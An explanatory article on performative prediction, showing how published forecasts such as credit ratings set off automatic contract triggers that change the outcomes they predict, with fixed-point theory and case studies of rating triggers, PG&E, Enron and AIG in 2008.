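# Automatic contractual and algorithmic responses to published forecasts

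## How a published forecast can set off action by itself

Most forecasts affect the world through people, who read them and decide whether to act. Some also feed directly into contracts, regulations and computer programs that respond in a way fixed in advance, whether or not anyone finds the forecast convincing. A loan agreement can raise a company's interest rate on the day a credit-rating agency (a firm that publishes opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay) lowers the company's rating. A risk model's estimate of next week's possible losses can oblige a bank to sell assets.

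The actions a forecast sets off can change the outcome it aims to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning its term for predictions that influence their own outcomes, which it calls performative. Its opening example is a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default as high, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. The bank acts on its own estimate, but when an estimate is public and other people's contracts depend on it, the publisher may not know which actions it will set off.

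### Five links

In every case, a publisher, such as a rating agency, a statistics office or an AI model, issues a forecast that meets a trigger (a condition on the forecast's value). An action follows and has some effect on the event being forecast. For example, a rating agency may cut a firm's rating below the minimum set by a clause in one of the firm's derivative contracts. The firm must then hand over cash as collateral (security for what it may owe), as the insurer AIG had to in September 2008. Having less cash brings the firm closer to default, the event the rating forecasts.

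Only the step from trigger to action is automatic here. Whether handing over the cash brings default nearer depends on how much the firm has left and who will still lend to it. An automatic clause can have very little effect if it only adds a tenth of a percentage point to an interest rate.

A "machine consumer" is a clause, rule or program that takes a published forecast as input and acts on it without case-by-case human judgment. Automation comes in degrees:

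- A trading program sends its order before any person has seen the input.
- A loan clause changes the interest rate by itself, though a clerk still sends the bill.
- A collateral clause creates a duty. A treasurer has to move the money and could, at the price of a breach, refuse.
- A termination clause gives the other party a right to walk away, which it may choose not to use.

The termination right belongs on the list only if its holders nearly always use it. This has to be checked case by case, because a lender may have good reasons to waive the right.

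Triggers also differ in how they respond to changes in the forecast. A threshold trigger takes the full action once the forecast crosses a set value, while a continuous trigger adjusts the action slightly for each small change, as when a lender prices every loan by its estimated risk. Thresholds are common where an institution has to turn a probability into a yes-or-no decision. For example, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe public schools that assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

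A headline reports something that has supposedly happened, and an inflation release measures a month that is already over, so neither is a forecast. They belong here because programs compare them with a condition and trade, just as they would with a forecast. In 2013, a hoax tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account moved US share prices. There was no real event behind it, so the move had to come from people and programs reacting to the text. Official data can be used to measure how fast and how reliably an action follows a trigger. They are no evidence that a forecast can bring about its own event, because trading cannot change last month's inflation.

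### A default forecast with a trigger at 20%

Suppose an agency publishes a probability p that a company will default within a year, and a contract has a trigger at 20%. The response function R(p) is the company's actual chance of default once the agency has published p.

In one hypothetical contract, a collateral clause forces a company to hand over cash if its forecast chance of default is 20% or more. Its chance of default is 10% if it keeps the cash and 30% if it hands the cash over. In a second contract, a rescue clause brings the company help, such as an emergency loan from its parent company, if the forecast is 20% or more. Here the chance of default is 30% without the help and 10% with it.

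| Published forecast | Chance of default, collateral clause | Chance of default, rescue clause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% |

A forecast p is self-consistent if R(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after everyone and everything has reacted to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a fixed point, meaning a prediction that accurately reflects the expert's beliefs after the expert has made it.

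Under the collateral clause, two forecasts are self-consistent, 10% and 30%. If the agency publishes either one, the default rate will match it. An agency that first guesses 15% will observe 10%, correct its forecast and stay there. One that first guesses 25% will end up at 30% and stay there too. Both forecasts will then be accurate, but three times as many companies will fail at 30%.

Accuracy scores favour one of the two forecasts, though. The expected squared error of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.21 at 30%, so an agency that cares about its score should prefer the milder forecast. That preference benefits the company only by luck. If the chance of default were 50% without the collateral call and 95% with it, and the trigger were 60%, the expected errors would be 0.25 and about 0.05, so the forecast that ruins the company would score better. *Performative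 Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes between reducing error by learning the world as it stands and reducing it by steering the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

The collateral clause can also make an accurate forecast jump after a small change in the company's condition. Suppose the cash call always adds 20 points to the company's chance of default. If the chance without the call rises from 10% to 19%, a published forecast of 19% can still be correct. If it reaches 21%, publishing 21% sets off the call, so the only correct forecast is 41%, which is 22 points higher although the underlying risk rose by only two. Manso (2013) found the same effect in a full model of credit ratings with feedback, where small shocks can lead to downgrades of several notches or to immediate default even when agencies rate accurately. He concluded that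 agencies should consider how their ratings affect a borrower's survival as well as whether the ratings are accurate.

Under the rescue clause, no single forecast matches the chance of default that results from publishing it. A forecast of 30% brings help, which lowers the chance of default to 10%, while a forecast of 10% brings no help and leaves the chance at 30%. The best available forecast is exactly 20%, which is still wrong by ten points. An agency that keeps replacing its forecast with the latest observed default rate will alternate between 30% and 10% indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 if it is below, so a model repeatedly retrained on its latest data alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0.

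Medicine has counterparts to both clauses, but clinicians rather than contracts determine the response. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares a mortality model with a hospital readmission model. A high mortality score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a high readmission score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

One solution is to forecast the outcome under each possible action. A forecast of "30% without help from the parent company, 10% with it" is correct whatever the agency publishes and whatever the parent company does. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider a Covid-19 forecast that sets off social distancing once it passes one half. They show that no unconditional forecast can be right in this case,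 but a separate forecast for each policy can. This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action. If a downgrade also frightens suppliers, conditioning on the collateral call alone is not enough. And a clause written for one number can't take two, so someone would have to redraft the contract.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the proofs of 1954

Economists discussed this problem long before responses to forecasts were automated. Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction seemed only to cause a new one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965),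 in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe an infinite regress in which the forecaster allows for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, separately showed a way out. They asked whether some forecast equals the outcome that it causes, and proved that one must exist if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous. For a single probability the proof takes a few lines. Consider the gap R(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap can't be negative, since no probability is below zero. At p = 1 it can't be positive. A continuous gap that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and there R(p) = p. (For several linked quantities the proofs need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises this.)

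The argument assumes continuity, which a threshold violates. Under the rescue clause, the gap is just over +10 points for a forecast slightly below 20% and −10 points at 20%, so it changes sign without passing through zero.

An upward jump in the response, like the one under the collateral clause, does not do this damage. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, a response that never falls as the forecast rises always has at least one self-consistent point, however many jumps it has. Self-fulfilling triggers therefore leave the publisher with at least one correct forecast, and perhaps several to choose from, while self-defeating triggers can leave it with none.

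Suppose the rescue clause had no sharp threshold, and the chance of help rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 15% to certainty at 25%. Between those points R(p) = 60% − 2p, and a forecast of 20% is now exactly right. But an agency that starts at 21% and keeps publishing the last result as its next forecast moves away from 20%. It sees 18%, then 24%, then 12%, and is soon back to swinging between 30% and 10%. If help phases in over the whole range from 0% to 40%, the response is gentler, with R(p) = 30% − p/2, and the same method produces forecasts of 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, closing in on 20%.

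These cases differ in how steeply the response changes with the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ < 1, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is the smoothness of the loss function and γ is its curvature. For a single probability and squared error, β/γ equals 1, so the condition is met when the response changes by less than the forecast does. At a threshold, the steepness has no limit.

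Above that limit, a stable model can exist but be impractical to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This result concerns models with many parameters. For one company and one continuous response, an agency with enough similar companies to test on could find a stable forecast by bisection, trying a forecast and checking whether defaults came out above or below it.

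Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 proofs also require the forecaster to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that the forecaster may never learn it. Contracts make this requirement slightly easier to meet. A clause with a trigger at 20% applies regardless of how credible the forecast is, and anyone who has read the contract knows the trigger. The effect of the resulting action on the company is still hard to know. Jordan (1980) had already objected to the existence claim itself, finding in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

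### Forecasts that randomise

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question and answered that a forecaster can always predict such events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the outcomes. This holds even when the chance of the event is a discontinuous function of the forecast. But the forecaster must be willing to randomise, and "accurately" has a particular meaning.

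That meaning is multicalibration. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, p the forecast and y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Each test is a function c(x, p) that gives some cases more weight than others. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every test in a chosen collection, so that its errors cancel out under each weighting. Perdomo's method runs an online algorithm, which revises its predictions after each outcome, and then draws at random from the prediction rules it produced along the way. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases observed.

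For the rescue clause, this means the agency publishes a forecast of 19.9% half the time and 20% the other half, at random. Help arrives in half the cases, and the overall default rate is 20%. The average forecast is 19.95%, 0.05 percentage points below that rate.

When the record is sorted by forecast, however, the forecasts turn out to be inaccurate. Of the companies rated 19.9%, 30% default, while only 10% of those rated 20% do. The agency passes only because a test that varies continuously with the forecast treats 19.9% and 20% almost identically. Perdomo's worked guarantees are for tests of that kind. His introduction informally states one theorem for all bounded tests, but the theorem itself requires them to be continuous in the forecast. The contract's trigger treats the two forecasts differently. No amount of randomising helps with a test that splits the record at 20%, because every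 forecast at or above that line is too high by at least ten points and every forecast below it is too low by more than ten.

Perdomo doubts that calibration is the right goal. In his threshold example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher forecast passes every continuous test, but its squared error is 0.25, about the largest possible. Always publishing 0% or always publishing 100% would reduce the error to 0.01.

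Farina and Perdomo extend the approach from single forecasts to whole models, and allow predictions to change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. They prove that a random mixture of the models produced by any "no-regret" algorithm is stable, without assuming anything about how the population responds. A no-regret algorithm does about as well in the long run as the best fixed model in hindsight. Ordinary retraining can be no-regret if it uses all past data. In the example that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, the forecasts settle near one half if the forecaster publishes the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one.

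This is a problem when a machine uses the forecast, because only the mixture is stable, and the clause responds to the single number drawn from it. Under the rescue clause, an agency that followed this advice would be choosing at random which companies get the emergency loan, and it is hard to imagine a rating agency defending that to its clients or its regulator.

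## Credit-rating clauses in loans and derivatives

Credit ratings are forecasts expressed as letters. Moody's testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* (2002) that its ratings measure relative risk, with a lower rating meaning a higher probability of default. Moody's scale runs from Aaa down through Aa, A and Baa to Ba, B and below. The Standard & Poor's (S&P) equivalents are AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB and B. Moody's adds the numbers 1 to 3, and S&P adds plus and minus signs, to mark finer steps called notches.

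The most important rating threshold in contracts separates "investment grade" (Baa3 or BBB- and above) from "speculative grade", or junk. In Moody's data for 1982 to 2002, 0.1% of investment-grade borrowers defaulted within a year, against 5.2% of speculative-grade ones. These are long-run averages, and default rates vary with the economy, so a rating doesn't give an exact probability of default. But a contract clause depends only on the rating, and a difference of one notch can decide whether the clause takes effect.

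### The clauses, from mild to severe

In December 2001, the month in which the energy trader Enron went bankrupt, Moody's asked nearly 1,900 US companies to list every clause in their contracts that depended on a rating. Moody's (2002) analysed the answers of the 771 that it rated Ba1 (one notch below investment grade) or higher. Of these, 87.5% had at least one such clause. Together they listed 2,819 triggers with 3,681 effects, since one trigger can have several effects as the rating falls further. The main kinds, in rough order of severity, were:

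| Clause | Effect of a downgrade | Number of effects | Share of all effects | Share disclosed in public filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing grid | Raises the interest rate | 776 | 21.1% | 42.4% |
| Collateral | Obliges the company to post cash or other security | 794 | 21.6% | 6.2% |
| Termination | Ends a swap, with any losses due at once | 313 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Early amortisation | Stops the sale of customers' unpaid bills for cash | 108 | 2.9% | 13.9% |
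| Default | Cuts off a credit line or other funding | 194 | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Acceleration | Makes a bank loan repayable early | 148 | 4.0% | 19.6% |
| Put | Lets bondholders sell their bonds back to the company | 110 | 3.0% | 45.5% |

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, by Herpfer and Maturana, gives the example of a pricing grid in a $2.25 billion credit facility that Walt Disney arranged in February 2005. Disney's interest rate was LIBOR, then a standard benchmark for lending between banks, plus a margin that depended on its credit rating. The margin was 11.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at AA- or better, 13 at A+ or A, 14 at A- and 30 at BBB- or worse, with one more step between A- and BBB-.

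A downgrade from A+ to A would therefore have cost Disney nothing. If Disney had borrowed the full $2.25 billion, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost up to $225,000 a year, and one from A to BBB- about $3.8 million a year. For a company that can borrow that much, the extra interest hardly changes the chance of default. The risk is greater for weaker borrowers, and Moody's warned that the extra interest can make it harder for them to meet the other conditions of their loans.

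Collateral clauses also appear outside derivatives. Some airlines, for example, have them in their contracts with the firms that process their card payments. As the airline's rating falls, the processor holds back more of the money from ticket sales, in case cancelled flights lead to refunds. This reduces the processor's risk but leaves the airline with less cash to operate.

Termination clauses appear mostly in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. If a company's rating drops below investment grade, the swap ends and the company has to pay whatever it has lost on the contract so far. Some swaps raise the price after a first downgrade, require collateral after a second and end after a third.

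Losing a credit line is worse, because large companies often keep one as a reserve in case they can't sell commercial paper, the short-term debt that they repay by selling more of it. A clause that cancels the line after a downgrade removes the reserve just as buyers are losing interest in the company's paper. AT&T planned to spin off its cable business, but it could use an $8 billion bank facility after the spin-off only if Moody's rated it at least Baa1. Moody's already rated it Baa2, one notch lower, so AT&T had to renegotiate before it could proceed with the spin-off.

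The most dangerous clauses call for early repayment, and complying with one can breach another contract. Northern Border Partners had to offer to buy back $475 million of its notes if either Moody's or S&P took its rating below investment grade. But making that offer counted as a default under its bank agreement. The company looked into removing the clause and decided it would cost too much.

A few clauses can justify a second downgrade without any default. If either agency cut Motorola below Baa2 or BBB, the lenders of a $1 billion credit line would gain a claim on its domestic inventory and receivables ahead of its other creditors. That alone would be a reason to lower the rating of its unsecured debt again, by one or more notches.

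### What outsiders knew

Only 22.5% of the triggers appeared in the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Excluding pricing grids, Moody's counted 306 disclosed triggers, or 10.9% of the total. One retailer lowered both percentages slightly. Its store and warehouse leases contained 402 near-identical clauses requiring it to buy outside insurance after a downgrade, and it disclosed none of them. Without those clauses, the overall disclosure rate would still be only about 26%.

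A rating agency can predict the effect of downgrading a company only if it knows the company's contracts. Before the survey, Moody's had no complete list of rating triggers, and some companies were unaware of triggers in their own contracts. Afterwards, Moody's knew far more about the triggers than the investors who read its ratings, because it had promised to keep undisclosed clauses confidential. It treated a refusal to answer as a negative factor in a company's rating.

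The survey relied on what companies chose to report, and Moody's thought it undercounted the triggers because some companies had written only "multiple occurrences". The survey is also more than twenty years old, but loans that depend on ratings remain common. Herpfer and Maturana put the market for loans whose interest payments depend only on credit ratings at $900 billion.

### Why lenders and borrowers agree to them

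Triggers protect lenders against the risk that a borrower's credit worsens after the loan is made. Without a pricing grid, a borrower in decline may eventually break one of the loan's conditions, which forces a slow and expensive renegotiation. Herpfer and Maturana explain that a grid delays that renegotiation and compensates the lender for the added risk in the meantime. Accepting a grid can also benefit a borrower by helping to show lenders that it expects to keep its rating, since a company that expects to lose its rating would be less willing to accept one.

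These arguments work best for the mild clauses. The right to demand early repayment protects a lender who uses it before the others do, but when many lenders hold that right, a downgrade can bankrupt the borrower and leave all of them worse off. Pamela Stumpp, who led the survey at Moody's, told the magazine CFO that the result was "mutual assured destruction". Each lender still has a reason to ask for the clause, because a lender without it would be repaid after those who have it.

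### PG&E and Enron

Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility owned by PG&E Corporation, was in financial trouble before any rating clause took effect. From June 2000 it paid sharply rising wholesale prices for power while its retail rates were frozen, and by the end of the year it had paid $6.6 billion more than it could recover from customers. On 4 January 2001 S&P cut its rating by five notches, from A+ to BBB-. PG&E's *Form 8-K* (2001) of 5 January, a notice to investors, reported that the downgrades gave the utility 90 days to regain a better rating or be in default on an $850 million credit line. According to the form, the downgrades also made it "extremely doubtful" that either the utility or its parent could sell new commercial paper.

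S&P warned that the banks might withdraw and that this could cause a liquidity crisis, and said it had not factored that possibility into its rating. It also considered a further downgrade premature, because it thought the dire consequences of doing nothing made California's legislature reasonably likely to act.

No rescue came in time. On 17 January the ratings fell below investment grade. That day the banks cancelled the parent company's two credit lines, and on 23 January they cancelled the utility's. By 1 February, according to PG&E's *Form 8-K* (2001) of that date, the utility had failed to repay $437 million of commercial paper and the parent $289 million. The defaults then spread to other contracts:

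- Trustees for $1.24 billion of floating-rate notes and $680 million of senior notes gained the right to demand early repayment.
- If other debt of more than $10 million became repayable early, $287 million of medium-term notes could follow after 30 days' notice.
- Some of the institutions backing the utility's pollution-control bonds could ask for early repayment of those too.
- Lenders to the parent's power projects gave notice that they could call on it for up to about $500 million.

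Stumpp told CFO that the downgrade let the banks stop funding the commercial paper, and that the unpaid paper set off the other defaults. The dates only partly fit this account, because the utility first missed a payment on its paper on 17 January, six days before its banks formally cancelled the credit lines. By then the downgrades had already scared off buyers of new paper, so they harmed the utility through investors' decisions as well as through clauses. No clause had caused the $6.6 billion shortfall. The utility later filed for bankruptcy.

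Enron depended on its rating even more, because other traders would deal with it only while its credit was good. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003) reports that Greg Whalley, Enron's former president, told investigators that the company's business model did not exist below investment grade. In November 2001, an S&P rating of BBB- triggered a clause in a $690 million note that required Enron to repay it by 26 November unless it posted collateral, according to Credit Suisse First Boston's *Market Flash* (2001).

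Much larger sums depended on the next downgrade. Two trusts that Enron had set up, Osprey and Marlin, owed $3.3 billion between them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001) reported that Enron would have to cover these debts if both its rating fell below investment grade and its share price fell below $59.78 for Osprey or $34.13 for Marlin. The shares had already fallen to about $9, so only the rating condition was still unmet. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron's Shares Fall on Debt Concerns* that Enron had warned it was unlikely to survive as a going concern if a downgrade set off its triggers.

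Enron's best hope was a merger with its rival Dynegy. Moody's officials believed that Enron could not keep an investment-grade rating without the merger, while the draft agreement let Dynegy withdraw if the rating fell. Either rating would therefore have proved justified, because an investment-grade rating would have helped keep the merger alive and a junk rating would have ended it. On the evening of 7 November, a Moody's committee decided to downgrade Enron to junk. When Moody's told Enron the next morning, Enron and its banks offered up to $1 billion of new equity and terms that made it harder for Dynegy to withdraw. Moody's then rated Enron just above junk. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs concluded that Moody's had changed its decision because of this new information, not improper pressure.

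On 28 November S&P decided that the merger was unlikely and cut Enron by six notches, from BBB- to B-. Moody's also cut it to junk. *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001) reported that the downgrade made $3.3 billion of liabilities payable. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days after the downgrade.

The triggers probably hastened Enron's collapse, but the company had much bigger problems. S&P testified that Enron had disguised almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges. Investors had lost confidence in the company well before the rating agencies did, and its shares traded at little more than $1 on the day of the downgrade.

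### How two ratings can both be accurate

In the earlier example, a collateral clause left an agency with two self-consistent forecasts. In Manso's model, the interest a company pays can have the same effect.

1. The company earns cash at a rate δ, which changes according to dδ = μ(δ)dt + σ(δ)dB. Here μ is the average direction of change, σ is the size of the shocks and B is a continuous random walk.
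2. Its debt costs C(R) a year, where R is the rating. A lower rating means a higher payment.
3. The owners keep what is left after paying the lenders, and cover any shortfall from their own pockets. They choose the default date τ that maximises the expected value of ∫ e^(−rt)[δ − (1 − θ)C(R)]dt from now until τ, where r is the interest rate and θ the tax rate. Their best policy is to carry on until cash flow first drops to some floor, δ_B, and then default.
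4. The agency wants only to be accurate. Each rating covers a range of default probabilities, and the agency has to put the company in the right one. In practice it sets cut-offs H, levels of cash flow at which the rating changes.

The owners' floor and the agency's cut-offs depend on each other. If the agency raises its cut-offs, the company pays more at the same cash flow, so its owners default sooner and the floor rises. A higher floor brings default closer at every level of cash flow, so the agency has to raise its cut-offs to stay accurate.

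Tarski's theorem therefore applies, so there must be a lowest and a highest pair of floor and cut-offs that are consistent with each other. Manso calls these the soft and the tough equilibrium. In the soft equilibrium, ratings are higher, interest is lower and owners default later than in the tough one.

One can find the soft equilibrium by starting from the most lenient ratings possible, working out when the owners would default, correcting the ratings, and repeating until nothing changes. The same procedure finds the tough equilibrium if it starts from the harshest ratings. If both searches give the same result, the company has only one accurate rating. This is always the case when the cost of the debt doesn't depend on the rating, because the rating then doesn't affect when the owners default.

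In Manso's base case, cash flow fluctuates around a long-run average of 1. The company gets the lower of two ratings once its chance of default reaches 20%. Its debt costs 0.75 a year after tax with the higher rating and 1.3 with the lower one, so a company with average cash flow makes money only with the higher rating. There are three equilibria, including one between the soft and the tough. If bankruptcy destroys 20% of a company's assets, the present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

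This result depends on how cash flow behaves. Manso shows that there is only one equilibrium if cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which it has no normal level to return to. The base case also assumes that the lower rating raises the cost of all the company's debt by 73%. Disney's grid added only 0.17 percentage points to the rate on one facility, so ordinary pricing grids are unlikely to create two equilibria by themselves. A company that has to keep renewing short-term debt is closer to the base case, because a downgrade can raise the cost of a large part of its borrowing within months.

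If a company has two stable equilibria, a small shock can cause the multi-notch downgrade or immediate default mentioned earlier. Suppose the interest rate r rises slightly. Owners then put less weight on future profits and default a little sooner, which forces the agency to be a little tougher. Usually the soft equilibrium just shifts. But if the company was already close to the point at which the soft equilibrium disappears, only the tough one remains.

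S&P called such situations a "credit cliff", and the trade publication IJGlobal gave Enron and the Californian utilities as examples. Enron's six-notch fall looks like a credit cliff, although the discovery of hidden debts or the loss of a merger partner could cause the same drop in a company with no triggers.

### Stress tests and competing agencies

Agencies disagreed about how to rate a company with dangerous triggers. S&P wrote in a December 2001 report, quoted by Manso, "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Solomon Samson of S&P told CFO magazine that if a company rated BBB- took on such clauses, a downgrade would set them off at once, and the agency would be destroying the company instead of informing investors about it. But ignoring the clauses makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise equal companies with different triggers will have different chances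 of default. S&P later accepted that ratings could reflect triggers.

Moody's chose a stress test in which it would assume that a company's most dangerous triggers had taken effect, and assess whether the company could still pay its debts without the credit lines it would lose. It also said it would not withhold a downgrade because of the damage a trigger might do.

Manso objects that failing this test does not show that a company deserves a lower rating. A company fails if it would default immediately under the tough equilibrium, even though a higher rating would be just as accurate and would keep it alive. An agency that downgrades every company that fails will bring about the worse of the two outcomes.

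Manso proposes giving agencies a small stake in a company's survival, such as a modest fee that the company pays until it defaults. An agency that cares mainly about accuracy would then consider the fee only when choosing between equally accurate ratings, and would pick the soft one. Agencies already take fees from the companies they rate, and Herpfer and Maturana found them less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost it more. This reluctance can also inflate ratings, a possibility Manso excludes by assuming that agencies put accuracy first. He also treats bankruptcy as the only source of waste, and concedes that the tough equilibrium might be better if lenient ratings encouraged owners to make bad investments.

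Competition between agencies can remove the choice altogether. Suppose two agencies each want to be more accurate than the other, and a loan's interest rate depends on the lower of their ratings. If both start out soft and one turns tough, the company pays the higher rate and its owners default sooner. The tough agency is now accurate and its rival isn't, so only the tough equilibrium survives. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating, the same reasoning leaves only the soft one. (This assumes that agencies look only at the company's current cash flow. Patient agencies that also responded to each other's past ratings could settle on any of the equilibria.)

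The outcome can therefore depend on which agency's rating the contract counts. Manso cites Wiemann (2010), who checked 50 randomly chosen loan contracts from 1993 to 2008. The highest rating counted in 22 of them, the lowest in 20 and an average in the other eight. Northern Border's notes had the more dangerous wording, since a downgrade by either agency was enough to trigger the clause.

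## AIG in September 2008

On the afternoon of Monday, 15 September 2008, the three main rating agencies downgraded American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion of assets. The downgrades entitled many of AIG's trading partners to more collateral, which AIG had to provide within 48 hours. It was on course to run out of cash by Wednesday. On Tuesday evening it accepted an emergency loan of up to $85 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

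AIG's collateral records, which investigators later published, suggest that the rating clauses played a smaller part in its collapse than the timing of the downgrade implies. The dates alone make it seem that the company would have survived without the downgrade.

### What AIG had insured

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the bond defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bond's face value and its value after the default. McDonald and Paulson (2015) explain in *AIG in Hindsight* that the seller can also lose money before any default. When a default becomes more likely, new protection costs more, so a seller who agreed to a lower fee has made a loss at current prices.

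AIG sold its swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. At the end of 2007 the swaps covered $527 billion of debt, but most of the trouble came from those covering $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. Investors in a CDO hold layers that absorb losses in turn, and AIG insured the safest layer. Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors in August 2007 that he could not see it losing even one dollar on the swaps.

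For more than a year, hardly any of the insured securities defaulted. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) puts the subsidiary's first loss from a default or similar event at $15 million, in the last quarter of 2008. By then AIG had posted more than $30 billion of collateral because the market expected much larger losses.

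### How AIG's rating entered the calculation

Many of AIG's contracts allowed the insured securities to lose some value before AIG had to post collateral. This allowance, called a threshold, often depended on AIG's own credit rating. McDonald and Paulson point out that an uncollateralized loss is equivalent to a loan from the swap's buyer to AIG. A downgrade could require AIG to post collateral for that loss at once.

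Suppose a bank holds swaps on securities with a face value of N, the securities have lost L in value, and the collateral threshold is a fraction h of N. The bank can demand total collateral of L − hN, or nothing if the loss is below the threshold. If a downgrade cuts h to zero, the bank can demand all of L, so the downgrade adds at most hN, however far the securities have fallen.

Goldman Sachs held swaps on $17.09 billion of securities, with a threshold of 4% for as long as AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA category. The threshold was therefore worth about $684 million. Treating Goldman's 44 contracts as one:

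- If the securities had lost 3% of their value, or $513 million, Goldman could demand nothing before the downgrade and $513 million after it.
- If they had lost 50%, or $8.55 billion, Goldman could demand $7.86 billion before the downgrade and $8.55 billion after it.

The French bank Société Générale had swaps on $18.64 billion of securities and a threshold of 8%, worth up to $1.49 billion. If the agencies downgraded either AIG or the insured securities, the threshold shrank and the bank could demand more collateral. The Royal Bank of Scotland had no threshold on its $1.35 billion, and AIG's rating did not affect how much it could demand under that part of the contract.

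### The calls before and after the downgrade

According to the dates S&P gave the Congressional Oversight Panel, it took away AIG's AAA rating in March 2005 and cut the rating to AA that June. It cut the rating again in May 2008, to AA-, largely because of losses on the swaps. Moody's rating on 14 September 2008 was the equivalent, Aa3, so AIG was still in the AA category and Goldman's threshold still applied. The next day S&P cut AIG by three notches to A-, and Moody's cut it by two to A2.

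AIG had published an estimate of the effects of such a downgrade in its August report to investors, in a passage reprinted in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). A cut to A+ by S&P and A1 by Moody's would allow counterparties to demand up to about $13.3 billion in extra collateral, and a further cut to A and A2 would allow them to demand about $1.2 billion more. Early termination of contracts could cost another $5.4 billion across the two cuts. On 15 September, AIG's ratings fell through both steps at once.

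McDonald and Paulson give the collateral calls on the CDO swaps, in billions of dollars:

| Date in 2008 | Goldman's calls | Société Générale's calls | All calls | Posted by AIG | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 7.5 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 9.0 | 4.3 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

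Total calls rose by $8.6 billion between Friday 12 September and Monday 15 September. AIG had estimated $14.5 billion for the two steps, but that estimate also covered its other derivatives and contracts under which it invested money for local governments, and it was based on prices from 31 July. So the gap doesn't show that banks held back from using their rights.

The thresholds that McDonald and Paulson describe can explain less than half of the $8.6 billion rise in calls that they present as the effect of the rating triggers. Goldman's calls rose by $1.09 billion, about $0.4 billion more than its whole threshold was worth. Société Générale's rose by $5.55 billion, at least $4 billion more than its threshold could explain. About $4.5 billion of the total rise must therefore have had some other cause.

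One possibility is that the banks lowered their valuations of the securities over the weekend, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Another is that the downgrade activated other terms in the contracts. (The thresholds come from a list dated December 2007, and the parties may also have changed them.)

Most of the collateral calls came from the fall in the value of the securities. Banks had already called $23.4 billion in collateral before the downgrade, almost three-quarters of Monday's total. Goldman's threshold was less than 7% of the collateral Goldman was demanding by then.

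### Where people still decided

As with other collateral clauses, people still had to make the calls and send the money. AIG's August report said that downgrades "would permit" calls and terminations, but that some trading partners would probably not terminate because they would lose valuable protection. AIG's payments also lagged behind the calls. On the day of the downgrade, calls rose by $8.6 billion from Friday's level, while the collateral AIG had posted rose by less than $0.7 billion. Goldman had received no additional collateral by Tuesday.

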